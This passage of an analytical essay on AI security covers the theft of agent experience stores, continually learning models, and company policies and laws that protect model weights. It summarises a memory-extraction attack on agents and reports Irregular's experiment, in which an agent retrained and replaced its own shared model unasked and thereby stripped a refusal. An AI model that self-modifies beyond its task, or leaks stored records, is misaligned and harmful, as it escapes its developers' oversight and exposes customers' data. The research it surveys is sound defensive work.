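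Smaller studies mostly agree that these stores transfer between models, though sometimes with a loss of performance. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026), libraries built by one Gemini model and used unchanged by another raised the second model's scores on five tasks by 10.7 to 32.8 points. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model using a library built by GPT-4o reached 98.5% on a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o itself. But in *SkillAdam* (2026), skills optimised with GPT-5.5 kept only about 81% of their performance when used by the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

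A skill library borrowed from another model can also work better than a model's own on some tasks and worse on others. In *GRASP* (2026), which used medical-record tasks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8% on unfamiliar tasks with GPT-5.4's skills and 56.3% with its own. On familiar tasks, it scored 76.0% with GPT-5.4's skills and 88.8% with its own.

The scaffold affects how much a thief gains from a stolen store of skills. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in two scaffolds (43.0% and 42.1%), but with the same skills it scored 61.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.1% in the third-party OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern, but GPT-5.5 did not. With Voyager's skill library, another GPT-4 agent, AutoGPT, succeeded in four of 12 attempts instead of none, which was still far fewer than Voyager managed without any library.

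Models used to be poor at writing their own skills. Li and colleagues found that model-written skills lowered pass rates by 8 to 12 points, partly because some contained confident mistakes. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that skills improved automatically over repeated rounds reach 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills and 45.5% with no skills. If this result holds elsewhere, a group that can't steal a good skill library could have a model write one, provided it can test the results.

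### How small a store is

The file that helped GPT-6-Astra most is no larger than 32 kilobytes per task, and a person could read that much text aloud over the phone in a little over half an hour. The Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes, about 49 million times larger.

Other stores are similar in size. The median public skill, with all its attached files, is 7.2 kilobytes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes learned instructions of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, or about 6 to 344 kilobytes at four bytes per token. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a weights file for months would not slow the theft of files this small.

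Complete records of an agent's work are much larger than the lessons it draws from them. The hardest research tasks that Zhou and colleagues sampled took about 131,000 tokens each, or roughly half a megabyte. Three million such records would take up as much space as Kimi K3's weights. A developer with millions of users could easily have that many, and they would be as hard to steal unnoticed as the weights. But a thief who can run a model on the developer's servers could have it summarise the records, then steal only the summary.

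### Who holds the stores

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few servers, but many different parties hold experience stores. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude summarise a user's conversations into a profile, which the developer normally holds. Coding agents read instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which customers usually keep with their code, so anyone who copies the code gets the files too. An agent with a large store needs a searchable database, which the customer may rent from a cloud provider.

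Li and colleagues counted about 2 million public skills in spring 2026, most on online marketplaces and about 235,000 from GitHub and similar sources. An earlier count in January found 37,000. Nearly a tenth of the marketplace category labels are for testing and security, so hiding one more ordinary security checklist would make little difference.

RAND considered weights easy to protect because the file is huge and few people need to read it. Most experience stores are smaller, and more people need to read them. Employees read and edit the notes they contain, and the agent has to load those notes as readable text whenever it works. But a thief who breaks into one customer's systems gets only that customer's notes, while stealing the weights would give the thief all of the model's capabilities.

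That protection may weaken if companies start pooling experience. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that skills based on several models' work reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's. If combining customers' records helps as much, a developer will have a commercial reason to collect them in one place, as far as its contracts allow, which would make a single theft far more valuable.

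### How agents reveal what they have stored

A thief may not need to break in, because an agent copies parts of its store into the model's instructions, which the model can repeat. If many customers share one store, one of them may be able to get the agent to reveal what it learned from the others.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on two agents, each with 200 stored records of earlier requests. The attackers could only send requests, like any other user. With 30 requests, they extracted 50 records from an agent that answers questions about medical files and 26 from one that shops online. Both were research systems, so the results don't measure how often commercial products leak records. But encrypting the database isn't enough to prevent this kind of extraction, since the agent has to decrypt the records to use them.

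The obvious defence is to give each customer a separate memory store. This stops one customer from extracting another's notes, but it also stops the agent from using what it learned with one customer to help the next. A developer could instead remove names and details and share only general lessons. Those lessons would still leak, and they may matter most for proliferation.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

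David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect data from agents' experience to eventually far exceed human data in both amount and quality. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality text people have written, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries nobody has made yet. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on measured results such as exam scores or a patient's heart rate.

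Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs.

If Silver and Sutton are right, records of experience could become one of a developer's most valuable assets, because competitors can't download the results of experiments that only its agents have run, as they can web pages.

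However, the argument is a stronger case for guarding the records than for neglecting the weights. Silver and Sutton mainly have reinforcement learning in mind, and AlphaProof's practice changed its weights. Training on experience can also work better than rereading it. *ReTTT* (2026) raised a model's success rate from 47.1% to 53.6% by putting notes in its instructions, and to 63.6% by training the same kind of experience into its weights. A developer that trains on its records puts much of their value into the weights, although the records stay useful for training the next model.

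The essay on continual learning presents both sides of whether notes alone could be enough. Context windows keep growing and models are getting better at managing their own notes, so models may not need to form memories the way people do, just as aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings. On the other hand, notes probably only help a model recombine ideas it can already represent. If so, an agent in a truly new field would eventually need new weights, however good its notes were.

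### Private know-how and dangerous capability

Much of what agents store is useful only in the setting where they learned it. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, a skill for handling PDF files that an agent had refined for one job role raised scores by 6 to 12 points in that role but lowered them by 5 to 7.5 points in another. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), one user's stored procedures gave moderate gains to a second user with very different tasks, but once the agent had kept learning from the second user, it did about as well as an agent that had started from nothing. A thief who used stolen procedures for similarly different tasks would gain only a temporary advantage.

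Stored experience also goes out of date. The robot programs in *SEAR* kept a 90% success rate under hardware faults that left the camera in place. When the camera moved, success fell to 9%, because the programs still assumed the old position. Notes on a company's network can fail just as abruptly when its administrators rearrange the servers.

Saved mistakes can last a long time. One agent in the same study saved a faulty test for whether it had placed an object correctly. The agent kept relying on the test, which reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong 91% of the time. Its final score was 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Thieves who can't check a store against real results may copy errors like this along with the useful lessons.

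General routines stay useful for longer and in more settings than task-specific ones. About half of the programs that Opus 5 wrote for RoboLab used skills it had saved in a different simulator, mainly routines for gripping and moving rather than solutions to particular tasks. The equivalent in hacking would be a reliable way to test software for a common type of flaw, rather than a list of one company's servers.

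A store is also less worth stealing if it is easy to rebuild. Zhang and colleagues built one for a financial benchmark using $2.90 worth of tokens, and the robot notes took at most 15 practice attempts per task. A rival who can practise on the same tasks doesn't need to steal stores like these. But if an agent had learned from 500 laboratory experiments at $10,000 each, its notes would contain the lessons of $5 million of work, including which approaches to avoid.

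Most agent records that businesses keep matter little for non-proliferation, even if their theft would hurt the firm. An insurer's notes on how it approves claims, for example, are a trade secret. An agent's notes on the insurer's passwords and unpatched servers are more dangerous because they would help someone attack that insurer, but they wouldn't make the attacker better at hacking other companies.

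A store of agent memory matters for proliferation if its contents work outside the place where the agent learned them and help with something dangerous that a thief's own model can't yet do. The most likely examples are the records of agents that search widely used software for unknown flaws or plan biological experiments. These records have no safety training to remove, and a thief can give them to an open-weight model that no longer refuses requests. Only a few organisations are likely to have such stores, so those organisations could protect them as strictly as model weights without affecting the ordinary notes of millions of other users.

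## Models whose weights keep changing after release

An agent's experience can also go into the weights, through continual learning. Most released models don't learn this way because the developer freezes the weights before release, so nothing a user types changes them until the next version. If training continues while people use the model, the developer has to protect weights that keep changing and may contain information customers never meant to share.

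### Where the new learning goes

The most direct way to update a released model is to adjust all of its weights, with the same procedure as in the original training. It is cheaper to leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, or adapter. The usual kind, LoRA, replaces a block of weights W with

W′ = W + B × A

Suppose W is a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers. B has 8,192 rows but only 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, so B × A is the same size as W. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% of the 67 million in W. A whole adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The developer can swap adapters for different customers, remove one to get the original model back, or add B × A to W permanently.

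An adapter does nothing without the base weights it modifies. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) proposes a design that increases this dependence by deriving most of the adapter from the base weights. In the example above, each new task would add only a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 numbers, per block.

A model can also update itself while it reads. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that changes its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. This is still research on small models. Google tested a successor to Titans on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

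### Why new learning erases old

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many skills. If an update follows the slope of the error on a new task, the error on an old task changes by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the step size, and g_old and g_new list how fast each task's error changes with each weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With two weights, g_old = (2, 1) and g_new = (−3, 1) give −6 + 1 = −5, so the old error rises by 5η. If the training data contains only the new task, nothing corrects this increase. The same problem occurs when one adapter learns several tasks in turn, as Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*.

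How much adapters help a model keep its earlier abilities depends on the training text. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model trained on 20 billion tokens of programming text scored 0.545 on tests of those abilities after a full update and 0.617 with an adapter. With mathematical text, the two scores were almost the same.

A model can lose much of its earlier knowledge when it learns single facts one after another. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts to models of about 1.3 billion parameters, then tested them on other factual questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% when all the weights were updated, by 71% with an adapter, and by 11% with the researchers' own method. Their method gives the model a table of a million memory slots and updates at most 500 of them at each step, choosing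 slots that the new fact uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses.

A smaller replication by Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, had less encouraging results. The method improved a half-billion-parameter model by 2.5 percentage points on medical exam questions with little forgetting. Full updates and adapters produced larger gains, but with more forgetting.

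It isn't clear how far these results apply to frontier models. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan (2026) thinks forgetting is less of a problem now, partly because large models have more capacity. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that trains a new adapter every day and replays a limited set of old examples. The system scored three to four points higher on both recent facts and older knowledge. But the developer has to keep those examples, which may include customers' data, and thieves could steal them as well as the weights.

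### What was in use by late 2026

The clearest commercial case is Composer, a programming model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison conducted with users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

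Composer is a borderline case, because each version stays fixed while people use it and the company tests the next one before release. Still, its update cycle is far shorter than the months between most model releases, which shows that a company can update a commercial model this often without ruining it. Learning from billions of varied tokens at once is probably much safer for the model than learning one fact at a time.

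In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* reported that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes changes to the weights after release as still under research. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. But in October 2026, *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* was still comparing places to store new knowledge so that endless updates don't erode a model's general abilities.

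### What a stolen snapshot misses

A thief who copies a continually learning model gets a snapshot that improves only if the thief can train it further. If the original model is updated every five hours, it will go through 480 versions during a covert transfer that takes 100 days. The thief also lacks access to the customers whose reactions are used to produce the next update.

The evidence from Composer suggests that a thief would lose little by missing some updates, since the measured gains were a few percent. The loss would be larger for a model whose updates contain information that changes quickly, such as newly discovered software flaws. If later updates had damaged general abilities that the thief wanted, the thief would lose less by missing them, or even benefit.

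A thief with lasting access may be able to keep a stolen model up to date. If the developer distributes updates as adapters of, say, 100 megabytes, someone who already has the base weights can copy each one in eight seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Sometimes the base weights are already public. Cursor says Composer 2.5 started from Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5, so everything worth stealing in it comes from Cursor's later training.

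### Secrets in the weights

Updates can also make stolen weights more valuable, because the weights may retain information that customers and employees give the model. Banerjee thinks a developer's methods could end up in the weights through online learning, in which a model trains on new data as it arrives, or through training on internal documents. A commenter on Banerjee's post objected that the methods behind today's models are probably not in their training data, and that a thief might not be able to extract them by prompting, even from a model without safety training.

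Experiments by the security company Irregular bear on the second half of this objection. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the original source. So weights can hold secrets that someone can extract, but the experiments don't show how much a thief could recover without knowing what to ask for.

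The commenter is probably right about models that learn only from public text and customers' tasks. A model that does research inside an AI company is different, because it sees unpublished code, failed experiments and arguments about what to try next. If the company trained the model on those sessions, someone who stole the weights could get the company's methods as well as the model. Securing the weights would then also protect the methods, and a company that guards its weights more strictly than its methods would have to keep such a model out of its less secure systems.

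How much customer data the weights absorb depends on the training method. Cursor's system learns from rewards, which mostly carry information about how well an answer worked, so it probably memorises less of a customer's code than it would if trained directly on that code. But anything the model does memorise is hard to remove. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with a retrieved document, which the developer can delete. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. If a customer leaves and wants its data removed, the developer can discard an adapter used only for that customer. If the data is in a shared model, the developer may have to go back to an older version and lose other customers' updates too.

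A secret in a shared model may also leak without theft, because any customer who asks the right question might get it in an answer.

### What the updating system has to reach

A developer can store a frozen model where almost nobody needs to change it, but a model that learns from use needs a path from its users to its weights. At Cursor, that path runs from software on customers' computers through data systems, training and testing to the servers that deploy the new version. An attacker who takes over the training system can read all the weights, and one who takes over the deployment servers can replace the model.

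Brundage recommends that people approve each transfer, which also becomes harder when weights change often. A model updated every five hours would need almost five approvals a day, which a company could manage. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. That would be 720,000 updates a day, so software would have to approve them.

A strict limit on outgoing data, the most useful protection against theft, can still work if training and use happen in the same data centre, because new data comes in but the weights don't have to leave. The limit is less effective if the developer runs the model at several sites. Sending a full copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 to another site every five hours means about 7.5 terabytes of legitimate traffic a day, which could hide a theft. Sending adapters instead would cut this to about half a gigabyte a day, but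 a stolen adapter is small enough to go unnoticed.

Irregular also tested a coding agent that had access to its own model's weights, the training tools and the means of putting a new model into service. The same open-weight model ran both the agent and an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. Without being told to train anything, the agent retrained the shared model and replaced it, which changed both the application and future copies of the agent. Capable models often proposed retraining in this situation, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

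This kind of retraining also removed a learned refusal from every service that used the model. People who want the refused help then don't need to steal the weights. Oxford AIGI describes a slower version, in which users with good reasons keep objecting to refusals and the model gradually learns that agreeing satisfies people. If that happened to a model with dangerous skills, ordinary customers could get help the developer had meant to withhold, even if the weights remained secure.

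### One pooled model or many separate ones

A developer has to decide whether its customers' experience should improve one shared model or many separate ones. Suppose 500 companies each use an agent to look for flaws in their own software. Every month, each agent learns two things that would help against almost any company and eight that apply only to its own network. The table compares the two designs after a year.

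| | One pooled model | 500 separate models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General lessons | Up to 12,000, minus duplicates | 24 in each |
| Local lessons | Up to 48,000, from all the companies | 96 in each, from one company |
| Most attractive to | Anyone who wants hacking skill in general | Someone who wants to attack one particular company |
| Places to defend | The central store and every site that runs the model | 500 if customers host them, or the developer's own sites |
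| Result of one theft | The base model and everybody's lessons | One company's lessons, and the base model if it is stored with them |

An attacker who wants to spread a dangerous capability would choose the pooled model, which has up to 500 times as many general lessons. It is also easier to defend, because the developer can concentrate all its security effort on a few sites.

With separate models, much depends on who stores them. Wilf-Townsend, who expects at least as many models as users if use changes them, asks whether they would stay with the AI company or move to users' own machines. If each of the 500 companies kept a full copy and had an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that none of them did would be

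0.98^500 ≈ 0.00004

So somebody would almost certainly steal a copy, which contains the base model that all 500 share. This makes separate learning on customers' machines the worst arrangement for protecting expensive base weights, even though each theft reveals little of what other customers' models have learned.

The developer can avoid this by keeping one copy of the base model on its own servers with a separate adapter for each customer. At 100 megabytes each, 500 adapters take up 50 gigabytes, and a thief who gets only an adapter can't run it without the base model. But someone has to track which model each adapter belongs to and what the adapter contains. People who share adapters publicly do this badly. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that only 7.5% of a random sample of 80 public adapters passed an audit of their origin. Of the adapters in the sample that would load, 66% did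 not match their stated base model. A company should keep better records than a public website, but it would also have many more versions to track if its adapters changed every day.

Separate learning has a commercial drawback, because when one customer's agent learns to find a flaw, the other 499 customers don't benefit. Cursor pools its users' experience for now, though Jackson and colleagues say it is exploring versions for particular organisations. A likely compromise is to train general lessons into the shared weights and keep local ones in adapters. That would protect customers from one another, but the skills that matter most for proliferation would end up in the shared weights.

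## What security standards, company commitments and laws protect

A cheap training method or an agent's notes on unknown software flaws could spread a dangerous capability as surely as a stolen model could. Yet almost every published rule on AI security is about model weights, and developers don't yet protect even the weights against the most capable attackers.

### What the companies have promised

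Protecting weights is one of the most common promises in AI companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found this promise in 11 of the policies it compared, while only nine defined the capabilities at which a model needs extra safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for every frontier developer. The recommendations refer repeatedly to "theft of model weights". For a model that could either automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups.

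Anthropic's plan for the biological case is less ambitious than the industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot follow "unilaterally". The company will keep its "ASL-3 protections", measures it adopted in 2025 and aimed mainly at criminals. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against tightening security, because a company can guard its weights better without waiting for others.

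Anthropic's commitments on methods are vaguer. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company aims to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." In a non-binding plan from October 2024, still published with the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), it said it would control staff access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (settings such as the step size in training). So Anthropic treats methods as sensitive, but neither document specifies a level of protection that an outsider could check.

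OpenAI was more explicit in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. It listed restricting access to "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights" among the steps it might take for a dangerous model. The April 2025 version lists more general controls, including encryption and giving employees only the access they need.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, covers the "exfiltration of model weights", meaning their unauthorised removal. It assigns a RAND security level to each dangerous capability, with SL2 for models that give serious help with hacking or biological weapons and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 seems too low for models that help with hacking or biological weapons, because RAND designed it to stop a lone professional with $10,000, and a criminal group with $1 million would be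 a much stronger attacker.

### What laws and codes require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its strictest duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer", but the company chooses the measures.

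The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of the weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this provision.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

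The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". That is the broadest list in any of these laws, but recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create duties themselves.

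The specific measures are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. These measures focus more narrowly on "unreleased model parameters". Signatories track the devices that store the parameters, limit who can read them and run background checks on people who might gain access. They must report a serious breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. They also set their own security goal by choosing which attackers they intend to stop.

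This focus on weights is likely to spread to other companies' policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the EU code and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own comparison and SB 53.

Technical standards also mainly emphasize weights. The SL5 Task Force is drafting a standard for the highest level of protection and builds on a scale that RAND designed for weights. RAND's matching scale for methods is the main exception, but none of these laws refers to it.

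### The export rule that named weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went further than any of these instruments by requiring a government licence to send certain weights abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", along with the chips needed to train them. "Dual-use" products have both civilian and military uses.

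The threshold was 10^26 training operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). At the prices in the earlier example, a run of that size costs about $225 million. The controls exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if they exceeded the threshold, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could also export controlled weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

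The second exemption reflected how quickly a model loses its relative value. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so the rule would have stopped covering most closed models within half a year. The EU code similarly exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download. This spares companies from guarding what others can get free, but it also means that a single open release can end the legal duty to protect every weaker closed model, however dangerous those models still are.

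Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had not completed the rescission. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, although officials had instructions to ignore it. GAO also concluded that the department should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress.

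### The order that covered access instead

The Trump administration then imposed a broader control on one company, Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the concern was a way to bypass the models' safeguards and get help finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

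The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It applied to foreigners of every nationality, including those living in the United States. The department withdrew it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

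Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was legally new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June.

The June order also stopped distillation of these models for almost three weeks, which a control on weights would not do, but it cut off every honest customer.

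### Which assets each instrument covers

In the table, "partly" means that a text mentions an asset, or includes it in a broader category, but sets no standard for it. For outputs, "partly" means that the text limits dangerous answers or addresses some copying but imposes no general duty to prevent distillation.

| Instrument | Weights | Methods | Environments and data | Experience stores | Outputs |
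| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy, roadmap and risk reports | Covered | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Covered | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
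| New York's RAISE Act | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| RAND's SL scale, the basis for the SL5 Task Force | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| RAND's ISL scale | Covered | Covered | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| January 2025 export rule (not enforced) | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| June 2026 order to Anthropic (ended) | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Covered |

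RAND's ISL scale partly covers environments because a grader is working code, which can count as a method. The column for experience stores is empty because none of the instruments treats an agent's records as a source of capability. Privacy law and contracts do protect some of those records, but their purpose is to protect the people and businesses the records describe.

### How far practice falls short

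On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other governments. The reviews put both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic disputed how the reviews were done.

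*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as below security level 3, the level at which a company can likely stop cybercrime syndicates.

Anonymous accounts of unpublished reviews are weak evidence by themselves, but these agree with what Anthropic has published. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, summarises the appendix on weight security in the company's second risk report. Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

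Anthropic's exclusion of insiders may help explain a rating just below level 3, because RAND's level 3 covers attacks by an insider who abuses existing access. Anthropic originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. In May 2025 it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone a state had compromised.

Security Level 3 is meant to defend against operations that cost up to about $1 million, which is less than a hundredth of what Banerjee thought a government might pay for a frontier model.

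The report lists ten controls on access to weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. These are sensible choices, and Brundage and others recommend the first two most strongly. But Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the limits on outgoing data have important exceptions. Even this much disclosure is unusual, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company disclosed a lot it did not have to.

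Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect because it is using more data centres, from providers whose security varies, and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as identity checks and measures against distillation block other ways to obtain its models' capabilities. The earlier comparison of routes predicts the same shift, so developers should strengthen weight security and defences against the other routes together.

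The measures against distillation are still limited. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve a model at coding, hacking or biology. To prevent this, it shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and uses a smaller model to paraphrase the short explanations the main model writes between actions. When the company tested the defences by training base models on the resulting transcripts, the models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. By the date the report covers, the full set of defences applied only to Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

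A focus on weights can miss unauthorized access to a model through its API, as one incident in the report shows. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They never obtained the weights, so a rule about stolen weights would not apply. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

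### A race against the company's own forecast

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027, a threshold at which it recommends SL4. Its target date for the main programme of security improvements is July 1, 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time its systems reach the threshold, but its dates allow for several months in which it has such a model and hasn't finished the improvements. That gap would be dangerous, because a stolen model that can do AI research could be very useful to a well-equipped thief.

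The company is also testing much stricter security. In May 2026 it doubted that networks cut off from the internet would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring how much such security slows the work, which is useful because neither RAND nor Brundage estimated this. However, the prototype did not include equally strict physical security.

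Another goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. This would help catch an insider who collects secrets from many teams. It would also create an archive of the company's research, which is what RAND's compartments are meant to prevent. The public version of the roadmap sets no separate standard for guarding that archive.

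Companies are also hiring people with intelligence experience. OpenAI, for example, has hired from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). People with that background may be more useful for protecting methods than weights, since RAND's experts were most worried about spying through people.

### Why rules name weights

Weights are convenient to regulate because they can be defined and tracked. SB 53 defines a model weight in one sentence, as a number in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine the output. A developer can list every copy of the weight file. An inspector can check who opened it, whether two people approved each transfer and how much data could leave the building. If a suspicious file turns up elsewhere, comparing it with the original will show whether it is a copy.

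In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security also argued that weights are valuable because architectures and supporting code are "often either publicly documented or subject to reverse engineering", and reverse engineering may be much easier than training new weights. This implies that the government should control the part that outsiders can't easily reproduce. That reasoning is sound as long as weights are harder to reproduce than the method. If training became cheap and the method became hard to reproduce, the same reasoning would favour controlling the method.

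A computing threshold also makes it clear who has to comply. Few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the rules don't apply to universities and small businesses. But a model trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations, which is Byrnes's guess, would be 5,000 times below the threshold, however capable it was.

A precise definition can also cover one way of storing a skill and exclude another. Suppose an agent learns a reliable way to find a common type of software flaw. If the developer trains this method into an adapter for a frontier model, the adapter's numbers are probably model weights under California's definition. A text file in which the agent saves the same method does not count as model weights, although it may help a different model just as much and is easier to steal.

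### Drafting a duty to guard methods

Any rule about methods has to define what counts as a method. American export law already defines "technology" broadly, as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of something. An idea in an engineer's head fits that definition. The term is workable because the government normally ties it to listed products, such as a type of chip. Mayer Brown notes that the June order did not identify the products for which Anthropic's models were supposedly necessary.

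A rule covering every method that materially improves AI would apply to everything from a new network design to a better way of removing duplicate web pages, so developers couldn't be sure whether they were complying. Dean's 1-kilobyte test for secrets is at least measurable, but someone has to rank each month's discoveries by usefulness, and an inspector would have to read the secrets to check the ranking.

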